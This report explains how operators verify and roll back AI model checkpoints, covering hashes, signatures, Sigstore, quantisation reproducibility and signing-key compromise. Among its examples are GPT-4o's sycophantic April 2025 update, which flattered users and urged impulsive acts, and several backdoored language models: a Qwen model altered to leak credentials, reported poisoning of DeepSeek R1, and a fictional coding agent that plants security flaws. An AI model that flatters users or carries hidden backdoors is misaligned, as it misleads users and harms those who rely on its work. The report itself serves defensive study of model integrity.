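# Can a compromised AI model be rolled back to a version known to be good?

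## What must be true for a rollback to work?

A rollback replaces the version of a program in use with an earlier one. Operators do this when an update goes wrong, because it is usually quicker than finding the fault, and they can do the same with AI models. Security agencies also recommend rollbacks as a defence against attackers. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written by the US National Security Agency with other American agencies and counterparts in four other countries, advises organisations to prepare for automated rollbacks so that they can return a compromised AI system to its "last known good state". This advice assumes that a good state exists in storage and that somebody can identify it. Both assumptions usually hold after an accident, but either can fail after an attack, and the people restoring the system may have no way of noticing.

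### Weights, checkpoints and the records around them

An AI model consists of program code and a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, a program runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a guide from Google, observes that no human can read the finished weights and predict what the model will do. Engineers who suspect tampering in ordinary software can take the program apart to see how it works, but they can understand a model only partly, by trying a small fraction of all possible inputs.

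A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Developers save checkpoints throughout a long training run so that they can resume it after a crash, so a developer who wants to go back generally has many versions to choose from. Besides weights, some common checkpoint file formats, including Python's pickle format, can carry code that runs when someone loads the file. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend replacing pickle with a safer format. A known-good baseline, the target of a rollback, is therefore a checkpoint together with its code and settings, plus evidence that none of it has been tampered with.

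Engineers can tell whether a file has changed by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that depends on every bit of the file. For example, SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives a file containing only the five letters "hello" a 64-character fingerprint beginning 2cf24dba. If the first letter is capitalised, the fingerprint begins 185f8db3, and nothing in it shows that the two files are nearly the same. Changing one of a model's billions of weights has the same effect. Comparing hashes therefore reliably detects a change, but it doesn't show what changed or whether the original was good.

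The hash needs protection too, because anyone who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it. One remedy is a signature, a value that the publisher computes from the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that somebody used the secret key to approve that hash. A provenance record lists the data, code, settings and people that produced the checkpoint. Chaudhuri and colleagues want developers to write one for every step that yields a new file, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to run the model on smaller machines). They add that after an attack on the training platform, these records let a developer quickly find the models that need examination and retraining.

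### Where an attacker can get in

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. It divides attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. Subversion can be as simple as a political slant. It can also be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, or a secret loyalty, which is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of some person or group. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time could not scheme for an attacker without a trigger, but might soon be able to.

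Sabotage tends to be easier to date than a backdoor, which helps developers choose a checkpoint to restore. Developers routinely record a model's error on test data at each checkpoint, so clumsy damage to the weights appears as a sudden jump in error, and the last checkpoint before the jump is a natural place to return to. A backdoor may not change the error at all. Developers can date sabotage this way only if they check the error, and Banerjee, in a blog post that preceded the report, suspected that some move too fast to run such checks.

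An attacker can reach a model at five points: the stored weights, the training data, the training code and tools, the signing or update system, and the staff. The stored weights are the simplest. An attacker who can write to the storage can edit the file or replace it with a model trained elsewhere, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack. Banerjee notes that a swap bypasses every defence based on inspecting training data. He recommends signed provenance and regularly comparing the weights in service with a reference hash. An older checkpoint is unaffected by this attack as long as the attacker did not also reach the archive.

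Data poisoning is harder to undo with a rollback. The attacker plants examples in the training data, and normal training then writes the unwanted behaviour into the weights. A checkpoint is unaffected only if the developer saved it before the model was trained on the poisoned examples, and it can be hard to find out when that was. Much of the data for early training comes from the public internet, where an outsider can plant examples without breaking into anything. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that datasets are often cleaned, copied and extended without getting a new version number, so even a record that names the dataset may not show what was in it.

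It is unclear how often anyone deliberately poisons training data outside a laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who they say backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. In his earlier post, Banerjee gave a different example, in which the mass of Pliny's prompts for defeating safety rules on the social network X unintentionally backdoored Grok 4. He added that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories. The two accounts may concern separate events, but they are weak evidence of how common deliberate poisoning is.

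Altered training code can compromise every checkpoint it handles, even if the data is clean. Chaudhuri and colleagues list the training libraries among the weak points, along with the routines that save and shrink models, since any of these could change the weights. They cite the SolarWinds attack of 2020 as a precedent in ordinary software. Intruders put a Trojan horse into the update process for critical network software, which opened backdoors at thousands of companies and in the US government. A checkpoint from before the alteration is unaffected, but old weights often have to pass through current tools before they return to service. If the attacker changed the program that shrinks the model for deployment, even a clean checkpoint will come out tampered with. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of later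 NSA advice, adds that attackers who control the infrastructure may not need to poison any data, because they may be able to alter how the system interprets its data.

Even sound old weights may do little good if an attacker takes over the signing or update system. An attacker with the signing key can make a tampered model pass any check that relies on the signature, and one who controls the update system controls the channel that should deliver the rollback. The attacker can also use a rollback attack, tricking systems into installing an old version with a weakness they can exploit. The operator then needs other ways to recognise the good checkpoint and to deliver it.

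An authorised insider can do any of this without breaking in. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, and they single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions cheating and Enron as precedents. Those are corporate frauds, and none involved an employee tampering with an AI model, so the rating rests on analogy. Insiders complicate a rollback because it is hard to date when their tampering began. After a break-in, investigators can look for a checkpoint from before the intruder got in. But an employee with proper credentials leaves what looks like an ordinary work record, and the first harmful act could have happened on any day since that person joined.

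### Four conditions

A rollback to a given checkpoint is sound when four things are true:

- The developer made the checkpoint before the compromise began.
- Its bytes have not changed since.
- The process that made it (the data, code, tools and people) was clean.
- The evidence for all of this lay where the attacker could not reach it.

Each condition can fail while the others hold or nearly hold, as a few invented cases show. Suppose an attacker edits the weights in a company's model store on 1 March. On 5 March the company makes its routine archive copy, computes the hash and locks both in a vault. In June it discovers the edit and restores the 5 March copy. The training run was clean, the copy matches its hash, and the attacker never accessed the vault. But the copy is still bad, because the attacker had edited the weights before the company archived them.

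An archive copy made in February, before the edit, may still have been altered if it sits on a disk that the attacker can write to. A hash stored elsewhere will reveal the change, but it can't restore the original file. The NSA therefore advises organisations to archive encrypted copies of each release, along with the hashes, in a tamper-proof location and to keep the encryption keys somewhere else.

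The process can be at fault without any intrusion. The February copy may sit untouched in the vault even though the model learned from a poisoned web page months earlier. Strictly speaking, the compromise began with that page, so the checkpoint also fails on its date. The two conditions are still worth separating, because an investigation will usually date the break-in, and a checkpoint older than the break-in looks safe even if it was trained on poisoned data.

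Organisations that run a model somebody else trained are in a particularly weak position. The NSA guidance is written for them, but they can follow all of its advice on hashes and archives and still have no first-hand knowledge of how the model was trained. According to the National Law Review, NIST, the US standards institute, asks organisations in one of its drafts to verify the provenance and integrity of training data as rigorously as they verify software and hardware.

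An old checkpoint may be intact and honestly made, yet impossible to verify because its hashes, logs and training records sat for weeks on servers that the attacker controlled. An operator who restored it would get a sound model, but could not have distinguished it from a forgery with equally consistent records. Retraining from scratch would avoid relying on those records, but it is enormously expensive for a large model and works only if the data and tools are themselves clean. Protecting the records in advance costs less. NSA recommends immutable backup storage, where nobody can alter an entry after writing it, and specifically mentions log data.

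All four conditions concern the checkpoint, which is only part of the running system. Operators also give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives with each user's request. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker could swap the prompt too, and that a malicious prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. Restoring the weights but keeping such a prompt would leave part of the attack in place. If the attacker's way in is still open, the restored model can also be compromised again.

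### An easy case: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publicly rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce these effects, and on Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

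OpenAI met the four conditions without extra work. It had made the change itself and knew the day it went out. The previous version had been serving users until that week, and there was no attacker who might have altered the stored copy or its records. OpenAI described no special check on the old version before restoring it, and had no obvious reason to make one. This was hardly an integrity failure by the IAPS definition, because the company had authorised the modification, even though it had announced little about it.

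The release process is less reassuring, because the update passed every formal check and its sycophancy became plain within a weekend of ordinary use. OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The restored version was "known good" only in a relative sense. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the update, and it claimed only that the restored version gave more balanced responses.

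### A hidden compromise

A well-made backdoor would draw no complaints. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional case of this kind, set in late 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal credentials at an American AI company, learn how its data filters work, and fill public code repositories with examples that will pass them. The company's next coding agent, a model that writes software, learns to insert subtle security flaws whenever it recognises American code. The company discovers this nine months after the release.

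That gap is part of the dwell time, the time between the start of a compromise and its discovery, and it is why the simple remedy that worked for GPT-4o would not work here. The release date does not identify a safe checkpoint, because the agent had learned its habit before release. The company would need to know when the poisoned code entered training, or when the thieves first got in, and it may know neither. Even a sound rollback would not fix the work the agent had already done. In the story, government and industry rewrite years of infrastructure because they cannot tell safe code from poisoned code.

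Banerjee thinks a backdoor that fires on all American code would fire so often that someone would quite plausibly catch it in testing before release. He worries more about a backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase, which the attackers could slip into code they had already penetrated. Such a backdoor would reach fewer victims but probably go unnoticed for longer.

The stakes are higher where models guide weapons or intelligence work, because every copy of a checkpoint has the same flaws. Banerjee and Aarne make the point about scale for coding agents, where subverting one model could compromise software across a whole economy. They also describe a hypothetical military drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker on the battlefield, then malfunctions or fails to engage the target. They do not apply the point about scale to drones, but if a whole fleet runs the same backdoored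 checkpoint, every drone will react to the same marker. The same would be true of intelligence analysts who all rely on one model that underestimates an adversary, which is another of their examples, and of police forces that share a model, which they do not discuss. A rollback also reaches the whole fleet, so if the operator picks a checkpoint that already contains the backdoor, every drone remains as vulnerable as before.

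## What does a signature on model weights prove?

Signatures are a good way to establish that an archived checkpoint is still the file that somebody saved. This has to be known before anyone can ask the broader question of whether the checkpoint is clean. AI developers now have a common format for signatures, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), published in June 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on the security of openly shared software. It works for models of any size and any file type, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

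### Signing and checking step by step

A model usually arrives as a folder. Besides the weights, the folder holds a configuration file, which gives the dimensions of the network, and a tokeniser, which cuts text into the units that the model reads. To sign the folder, the OMS software does four things:

1. It computes a hash of every file. It can split very large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.
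2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a small separate file and leaves the model unchanged.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why one signature covers the whole list. If each file had its own, users would have to fetch and check many signatures, and files from different versions could be mixed. Somebody could pair this year's weights with last year's tokeniser, for instance, and both would pass. Because the signature is in a separate file, nobody has to adapt OMS to each new model format.

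According to the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the user's program checks a model by first verifying the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with those listed in the manifest. This order makes sense because the list can't be trusted until the user knows who wrote it.

Suppose a publisher signs a folder of three files, and an attacker later changes one number in the weights. The user's program would find something like this (the hashes are invented and shortened):

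| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file on disk | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4b1f… | 4b1f… | yes |
| tokenizer.json | 90ce… | 90ce… | yes |
| weights.safetensors | 7ad2… | e35b… | no |

The signature check passes because nobody has touched the manifest. The hash comparison then fails on the weights, and the program rejects the whole model.

A more careful attacker would also write e35b into the manifest. All three hashes would then match, but the signature would no longer be valid for the manifest, so the first check would fail. The attacker could then sign the new manifest with their own key. That signature would be valid, and only a user who requires the publisher's key or identity would notice the change. The software therefore has no default signer, and users must state whose signature they expect.

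### Long-lived keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets the publisher choose the key. The simplest option is a key pair that the publisher generates once and keeps using. Users have to get the public key from a source they trust, and anyone who copies the secret key can sign tampered models until somebody notices.

A certificate deals with the first of these problems. It is a statement, signed by an authority that users already trust, that a particular public key belongs to a particular organisation. A large company can act as its own authority. Certificates do not prevent theft of the secret key, but publishers can make it harder to steal by keeping it in a hardware device that signs on request.

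Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids keeping a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this would work in training. The training system logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority issues that identity a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The system signs the model, enters the signature and certificate in a public log, and uploads the model with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry. Users can still check the signature years later, because the certificate only had to be valid at the time of signing.

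The identity can belong to an automated process as well as to a person. On GitHub, for example, the process's identity includes the name of the workflow file that ran. A developer can therefore require the training system's signature on every checkpoint and reject any checkpoint signed from a personal account.

Sigstore records signing events in a transparency log, a list that the operator can add entries to but cannot secretly remove them from. Such logs usually rely on a tree of hashes. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who kept an earlier root can demand proof that the current log still contains everything it contained then. Proving that an entry is present also takes little data, because the user needs only one neighbouring hash at each level to recompute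 the root, which is 20 hashes for a log of a million entries.

Sigstore's log does not block any signature, so Sigstore overstates its protection when it presents the log as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. The insider leaves a public entry, but the company will find it only if it watches the log for its own identity. The documentation advises signers to do so, and in October 2025 the project was still developing a tool to help them.

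Google, which helped develop the software, recommends Sigstore as the default, partly because the average developer does not want to manage keys and replace them if they are stolen. A public log is less suitable for secret models because its entries could show outsiders when a company signs something. The company can run a private Sigstore system instead, but an intruder deep inside the company might then also reach the log and could rewrite it undetected unless somebody outside had kept copies of the log's root.

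### What a valid signature leaves open

When both checks pass, the user knows that the weights match the bytes somebody signed and that the signer controlled a particular key or identity. A reliable log entry also shows roughly when the weights were signed. A signature made with a bare key doesn't prove the date, because the key's holder can write a false one.

The signing date is useful in a rollback. If a log shows that a developer signed a checkpoint on 20 February, an intruder who first got in during March cannot have edited it. But the log cannot show when the intruder got in, and one who got in during January could have edited the checkpoint before it was signed.

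How soon the developer signs also matters. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. In the earlier example, the company archived its weights four days after an attacker had edited them, so a signature made with the archive copy would have covered the attacker's version. A signature from the end of training would have exposed the edit. Investigators could also have used the two signatures to identify which weeks to examine.

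A signature doesn't show how the model got its weights. Google says signing lets users trust a model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". If poisoned data or altered training code put a backdoor into the weights before the developer signed them, the signature covers the backdoor too.

A model with a valid signature can still behave badly. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that Alibaba lets anyone download. When the trigger appeared while the altered model was running in a coding tool, the model leaked the project's credentials. ProjectDiscovery could have signed this model, and the signature would have been valid. A user who required Alibaba's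 signature would have rejected the model, but that check works only if Alibaba signs its models.

According to the same article, guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA is to establish where a model came from before testing it. They reason that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". A signature, however, does not establish how a model behaves.

### Signing statements about a model

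Developers can also sign statements about a model. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a score on a test. It also describes three levels of maturity that organisations can work through:

- Level 1, basic integrity: the publisher treats the model as a sealed file and binds its contents to the identity of whoever made it.
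- Level 2, chained signatures: each signature links a model to the components it came from, so that users can trace a fine-tuned model back to its base model.
- Level 3, structured statements: the publisher signs detailed records of how it developed the model, and users' systems apply rules to them automatically, for example by rejecting models trained on unapproved data.

The higher levels would help far more with a rollback. If investigators discover that a dataset was poisoned, they can't tell from a level 1 signature which checkpoints were trained on it. Signed records of inputs would let them list those checkpoints.

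But these records are only as reliable as the signer. CoSAI calls its approach a claimant model, in which users decide whom to believe and can stop believing a signer whose claim turns out to be false. This is a sensible way to deal with suppliers, but it works less well when the signer is the developer's own training system and an attacker controls it, because the attacker can make it sign a false list of datasets.

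Most of this was still a plan in 2025. Maruseac and colleagues expected to add fields to the OMS manifest later, and the October documentation described signed model cards (published summaries of a model) as an idea for the future. In practice, the software offered roughly level 1.

### Who signs models, and what it costs

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025) reports that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog, its download site, since March 2025, and claims that no other major model hub had done so before. IBM signs models in its Granite family through Sigstore, using its own identity service, but still calls the feature experimental and warns that changes may break it.

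Most shared models appear to lack this protection. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that the sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, and that many repositories give only limited cryptographic assurance about where a model came from or whether it was later changed. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies that use an unsigned model to record its integrity as an open risk.

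Cisco's toolkit offers a partial substitute. It compares the design, tokeniser and weights of two models to assess whether they share an origin, and some of the patterns it uses survive fine-tuning. Investigators could use it to work out where an unlabelled checkpoint came from, but not whether it was safe, because a backdoored copy shares its origin with the clean model.

The time it takes to sign an archive is a poor reason not to do it. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, found that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, less than the 34 seconds needed to save it. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, put the time for a typical 100-gigabyte model at several minutes. This is consistent with the GPT2-XL result, which implies about seven minutes for 100 gigabytes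 if each weight takes up four bytes. Even an hour of hashing for a much larger model would be trivial compared with retraining it.

The overhead matters more to an operator who checks the weights every time a server loads them. Gan and Ghodsi favour checking this often because an insider can change a file after the first check. They cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. That case is a closer precedent for insider tampering than the corporate frauds that Banerjee and Aarne mention.

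Their program, Sentry, hashes the model on the graphics processor that will run it. In the best case, this was 269 times as fast as hashing on the ordinary processor. With SHA-256, which many ordinary processors have special circuits for, it was between 1.1 and 30 times as fast. Spoczynski and Melara, who propose a similar system, see another advantage in checking and running the model on the same chip, because an attacker may be able to alter the weights as they move from one chip to another.

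### When the signed file is not the file that runs

Many users run a quantised copy of the file that the developer signed, with each weight stored in around 4 bits instead of 16. A third party has usually made the copy, and the original signature does not cover it because its bytes are different. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could confirm that a copy came from the signed file by repeating the quantisation and checking that the result is identical.

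Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in August 2026 for GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers. Two held no usable weights, and none of the other 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the quantising. This result partly reflects the study's criteria, which required a record of how the quantising program was compiled. GGUF has no field for that, and it was the only thing missing from 148 repositories. The other 50 also lacked the source weights or the calibration data, which tell the program which weights matter most.

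How the program was compiled can change the weights it produces. The program groups the weights into small blocks. For each block it searches for a scale, a number that turns the short stored codes back into approximate weights with as little error as possible. The search involves many multiplications followed by additions. Some compilers merge the two operations into one step, called floating-point contraction, which rounds once instead of twice. In three-digit arithmetic, for example, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.01 if the machine rounds the product first, but 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end. When two scales are almost equally good, such a difference can change which one the program chooses, and therefore the codes it stores.

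Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from one publisher, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. They could reproduce only one from the information on the models' web pages. The pages didn't give the floating-point contraction setting or the recipe, which lists how many bits each part of the model gets. The recipe was needed because some files labeled "4-bit" kept certain parts at higher precision. When Liu and Tsai supplied both settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers, and five matched on arm64, the type in recent Macs. They compared only the weights, not the descriptive data stored with them. The file that failed on both processor types came from an older release of the program, which also adapts its calculations to the processor it is compiled on.

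A patient verifier without a full record can therefore sometimes succeed by guessing the settings. Liu and Tsai showed this for at least three of the 198 repositories. Their trial covered few models and only quantisation on ordinary processors, so it is unknown how many more would work. Methods that run on graphics processors may be harder to repeat.

Developers could fix much of this by turning contraction off, which made the two processor types agree in most of the tests. In the one model where Liu and Tsai measured quality, this raised prediction error by 0.06 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero. As of September 2026, contraction was still on by default. Developers also need to keep the calibration file itself. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers.

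If a verifier accepts copies that nearly match the original, an attacker could make harmful changes small enough to pass. Liu and Tsai calculated that, for a model with 1.5 billion weights, a verifier who did not know the original settings would have to tolerate up to about two million small, randomly placed edits. Carefully chosen edits are more dangerous than random ones. By slightly changing the numbers for a single word, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", without triggering any of their statistical checks. This kind of edit worked in two of three attempts.

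A company might sign and archive its full-precision weights but serve a quantised copy. After a break-in, it could use the signature to verify the archived weights, but not the copy in service. It could get a working model by quantising the archived weights again with clean tools, but unless it had kept the original settings, the new copy would probably differ slightly from the old one. The company could not then compare the two to find out whether anyone had tampered with the old copy, and its earlier tests would strictly apply only to the old copy.

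CoSAI proposes signing every derived model separately. Liu and Tsai object that such a signature shows only who made the copy, since a dishonest quantiser can sign a backdoored file. This objection is weaker when a company quantises its own models, although the machine it uses must still be uncompromised. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever makes the copy should sign a list of everything that went into it: the hash of the source weights, the recipe, the calibration file and the build settings. Independent parties could then repeat the process and publish their results in a transparency log. The most useful baseline for a rollback would include the exact file that served users, the signed original and this list.

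Even a perfect match doesn't rule out a backdoor. Earlier researchers showed that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until somebody quantises them. An honest quantiser would produce a backdoored model, and anyone repeating the work would get the same file. Liu and Tsai's preliminary attempt at one such attack on a small model failed, so it may not be easy to carry out. If one succeeds, clean tests of the signed original are little evidence that the quantised copy people use is safe.

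## What if the signing keys or the update system were taken over?

A developer restoring an old checkpoint uses old signatures to help choose it, and usually has to sign it again before sending it to the machines that will run it. If an attacker could sign in the developer's name, both the old and new signatures may be unreliable. The repair depends on whether the attacker stole the key, misused the signing service, or altered the files before the developer signed them.

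### Stolen keys, misused signers and altered builds

*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes a break-in at Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, in August 2008. An intruder got into the server that signed Fedora's software and may have copied the secret signing key. A passphrase protected the key, but staff typed the passphrase on that server, where the intruder could have recorded it. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one. This was a poor way to recover, because anyone who had stolen the old key could have sent out a false replacement in the same way.

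Red Hat, which makes another version of Linux, was also attacked at about the same time. The intruder used its signing system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe because it was stored in custom hardware and nobody could extract it without physical access. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key. The two are equivalent for a user deciding whether to install a file, but the developer can recover more easily from misuse of a key than from its theft. The misuse ends when the developer locks the intruder out, and if the signing service keeps a protected record of its requests, the developer can use it to list the bad signatures, which the victim of a stolen key cannot do.

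In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, the intruders got a backdoor signed without needing the key or the signing service. They put a program on the company's build server, the machine that turns source code into a finished product. Whenever the server built SolarWinds' network software, the program replaced a source file with a malicious one, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result with its own certificate. The company estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed validly signed updates containing the backdoor.

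A new key would not have helped SolarWinds, because the altered server would have kept producing malicious files for the company to sign. An AI developer would have the same problem if an attacker had altered its training code or its quantising program. Samuel and colleagues assume that the developer's internal processes are secure, so their methods for recovering from key theft help only once the developer has clean machines.

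### Two attacks that reached AI companies in 2026

OpenAI replaced signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026, both times because of attacks on open-source software. The first attack was on Axios, a library that programs use to send web requests. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026) reports that Google blamed the attack on a North Korean group, which had hijacked a maintainer's account and published two poisoned versions of the library. On 31 March, one of these versions ran in the automated process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps, including ChatGPT. That process had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI replaced the certificate, although its *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malicious code probably failed to copy it, partly because of the order in which the steps in the signing process ran.

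The second attack began on 11 May with TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from a project that defines security levels for software builds, describes how it worked:

1. The attacker proposed a code change from outside. A badly configured check ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release process would later read.
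3. When the release process next ran, the planted code copied an identity token from memory. The attacker used the token to obtain valid signatures through Sigstore and publish malicious packages.

NIST's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) records 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all published within about six minutes. Their attestations named the correct repository and workflow, so users who checked that the packages came from TanStack would still have accepted them. With Sigstore, TanStack didn't have to protect a long-lived signing key, but the attacker needed to publish as TanStack for only a few minutes.

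The attack then spread to companies that used the packages. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attack affected two employees' devices and that the attackers took some credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. The company found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but replaced them all. The old Mac certificate appears to have been the one OpenAI had introduced only weeks earlier, after the Axios attack.

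The attackers published malicious versions of the libraries that customers use to connect to models from Mistral, a French AI company. The company removed them after about three hours (Mistral, 2026). The JavaScript versions did nothing because they referred to a missing file, but the Python version stole credentials from Linux machines. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) notes that the public repository contained no commit or release run for the Python version. A user could have caught it by comparing the package with the repository, though the same check would not have caught the TanStack packages.

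Neither OpenAI nor Mistral reported any change to model weights. The incidents show that attackers can get close to an AI company's signing process, but they are not examples of a tampered model being distributed with a valid signature.

SLSA recommends build systems that isolate each build's cache and keep the signing identity out of the build's reach, which would have stopped the TanStack attack. It also points out that the malicious packages came from failed runs, so a simple alert could have exposed them within minutes. Against attacks like the one on SolarWinds, it suggests that independent parties build the same source code and compare the results. Doing this for a model would be much harder because it would mean repeating the training.

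### Why revoking a key does not sort its signatures

Revoking a key means telling users to stop trusting it. If they then reject everything the key ever signed, they also lose the good files. OpenAI waited about a month after each incident before fully revoking its Mac certificate because revocation could have blocked new downloads and first launches of its genuine older apps.

OpenAI could wait because its signature was not the only check. Apple also has to approve Mac apps, a step called notarisation, and Macs block unapproved apps by default. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new approvals under the old certificate. It also reviewed all past approvals and found none that were unexpected. Without a second check, a thief could have used the certificate throughout the waiting period.

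To roll back a model, the developer wants to keep trusting the old key's good signatures, possibly for years. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard from a small security company, proposes three levels of keys: a root key that lasts for years, model-signing keys that last for months, and output-signing keys that last for days or weeks. If an output-signing key is compromised, the provider removes it from a public list and users reject all outputs signed with it. This is reasonable for outputs, which users mostly check soon after receiving them. But the draft has no procedure for a compromised model-signing key, even though the developer might need to keep trusting that key's signature on an old checkpoint.

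A thief who steals a signing key can backdate signatures, so rejecting only those dated after the theft is not enough. Suppose a thief steals a key on 1 March and the developer finds out on 20 March. The developer announces that signatures dated before March are still good. The thief can then sign a tampered checkpoint and date the signature 10 February, and it will pass the same mathematical check as a real signature from that day.

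### Timestamps and logs

A timestamping service can prevent this kind of backdating. The developer sends it the hash of a new signature, and the service adds the current time and signs both with its own key. The thief in the example could get a timestamp for 20 March, but not one for 10 February. Users can then accept the old key's signatures that were timestamped before March and reject the rest.

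To rely on a signature's timestamp, the developer must know a date on which the key was still safe. If the theft could have happened at any time since January, the cautious cutoff is the end of December, and even a genuine checkpoint from February is rejected. The developer must also have timestamped each signature when it was made, because a timestamp added during the investigation shows only that the signature existed by then.

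An entry in a transparency log can serve the same purpose, but the log's operator writes the date in each entry, so a compromised operator could add an entry in March and date it February. Someone who had kept the root hash from the end of February could expose this, but a user who sees only the current log could not.

A compromised operator can also show different versions of the log to a device and to the developer. The device's version might contain a tampered release that the developer's version leaves out. Both versions would pass every internal check, since each has its own consistent tree of hashes, so the developer could monitor the log and never see the tampered release. The developer and the device would notice the difference only if they compared their root hashes.

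Witnesses are one way to force this comparison. These independent organisations sign a new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. A device accepts a root only if several witnesses have signed it, so an attacker would have to compromise or deceive that many witnesses as well as the operator. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues) proposes an update system with similar collective signatures, so that no single party can approve a release. Collective signatures, which can be sent with the release, suit devices with poor connections.

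### How The Update Framework divides authority

Most update systems that Samuel and colleagues examined in 2010 would fail if an attacker obtained one important key. Their alternative, The Update Framework (TUF), is a set of rules for distributing software that limits what each key can do. TUF treats the files it delivers as opaque, so it works for model weights too. It has four main roles, each of which signs its own small file:

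- Root lists the keys that devices should trust for every role, including root itself.
- Targets lists the hashes and sizes of the files that devices may install.
- Snapshot lists the current version of every targets file, which stops an attacker from combining lists from different dates.
- Timestamp identifies the latest snapshot. An automated process signs it again at short intervals, so its key has to be online.

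Each role can have several keys and a threshold for how many of them must sign. With a threshold of three, a thief who has two keys can't sign for the role. The Update Framework's specification says that root, targets and snapshot keys should be kept offline. All four files have an expiry date and a version number, and a device refuses any file that has expired or has a lower version number than the one it already trusts.

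Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with each role's keys if the attacker could also answer devices' requests for updates. This table gives their main results, using the current name for snapshot, which they called the release role:

| Roles the attacker controls | Can install malicious files | Can hide new updates |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until another role's file expires |
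| Snapshot | No | No |
| Targets | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires |
| Root | Yes | Yes |

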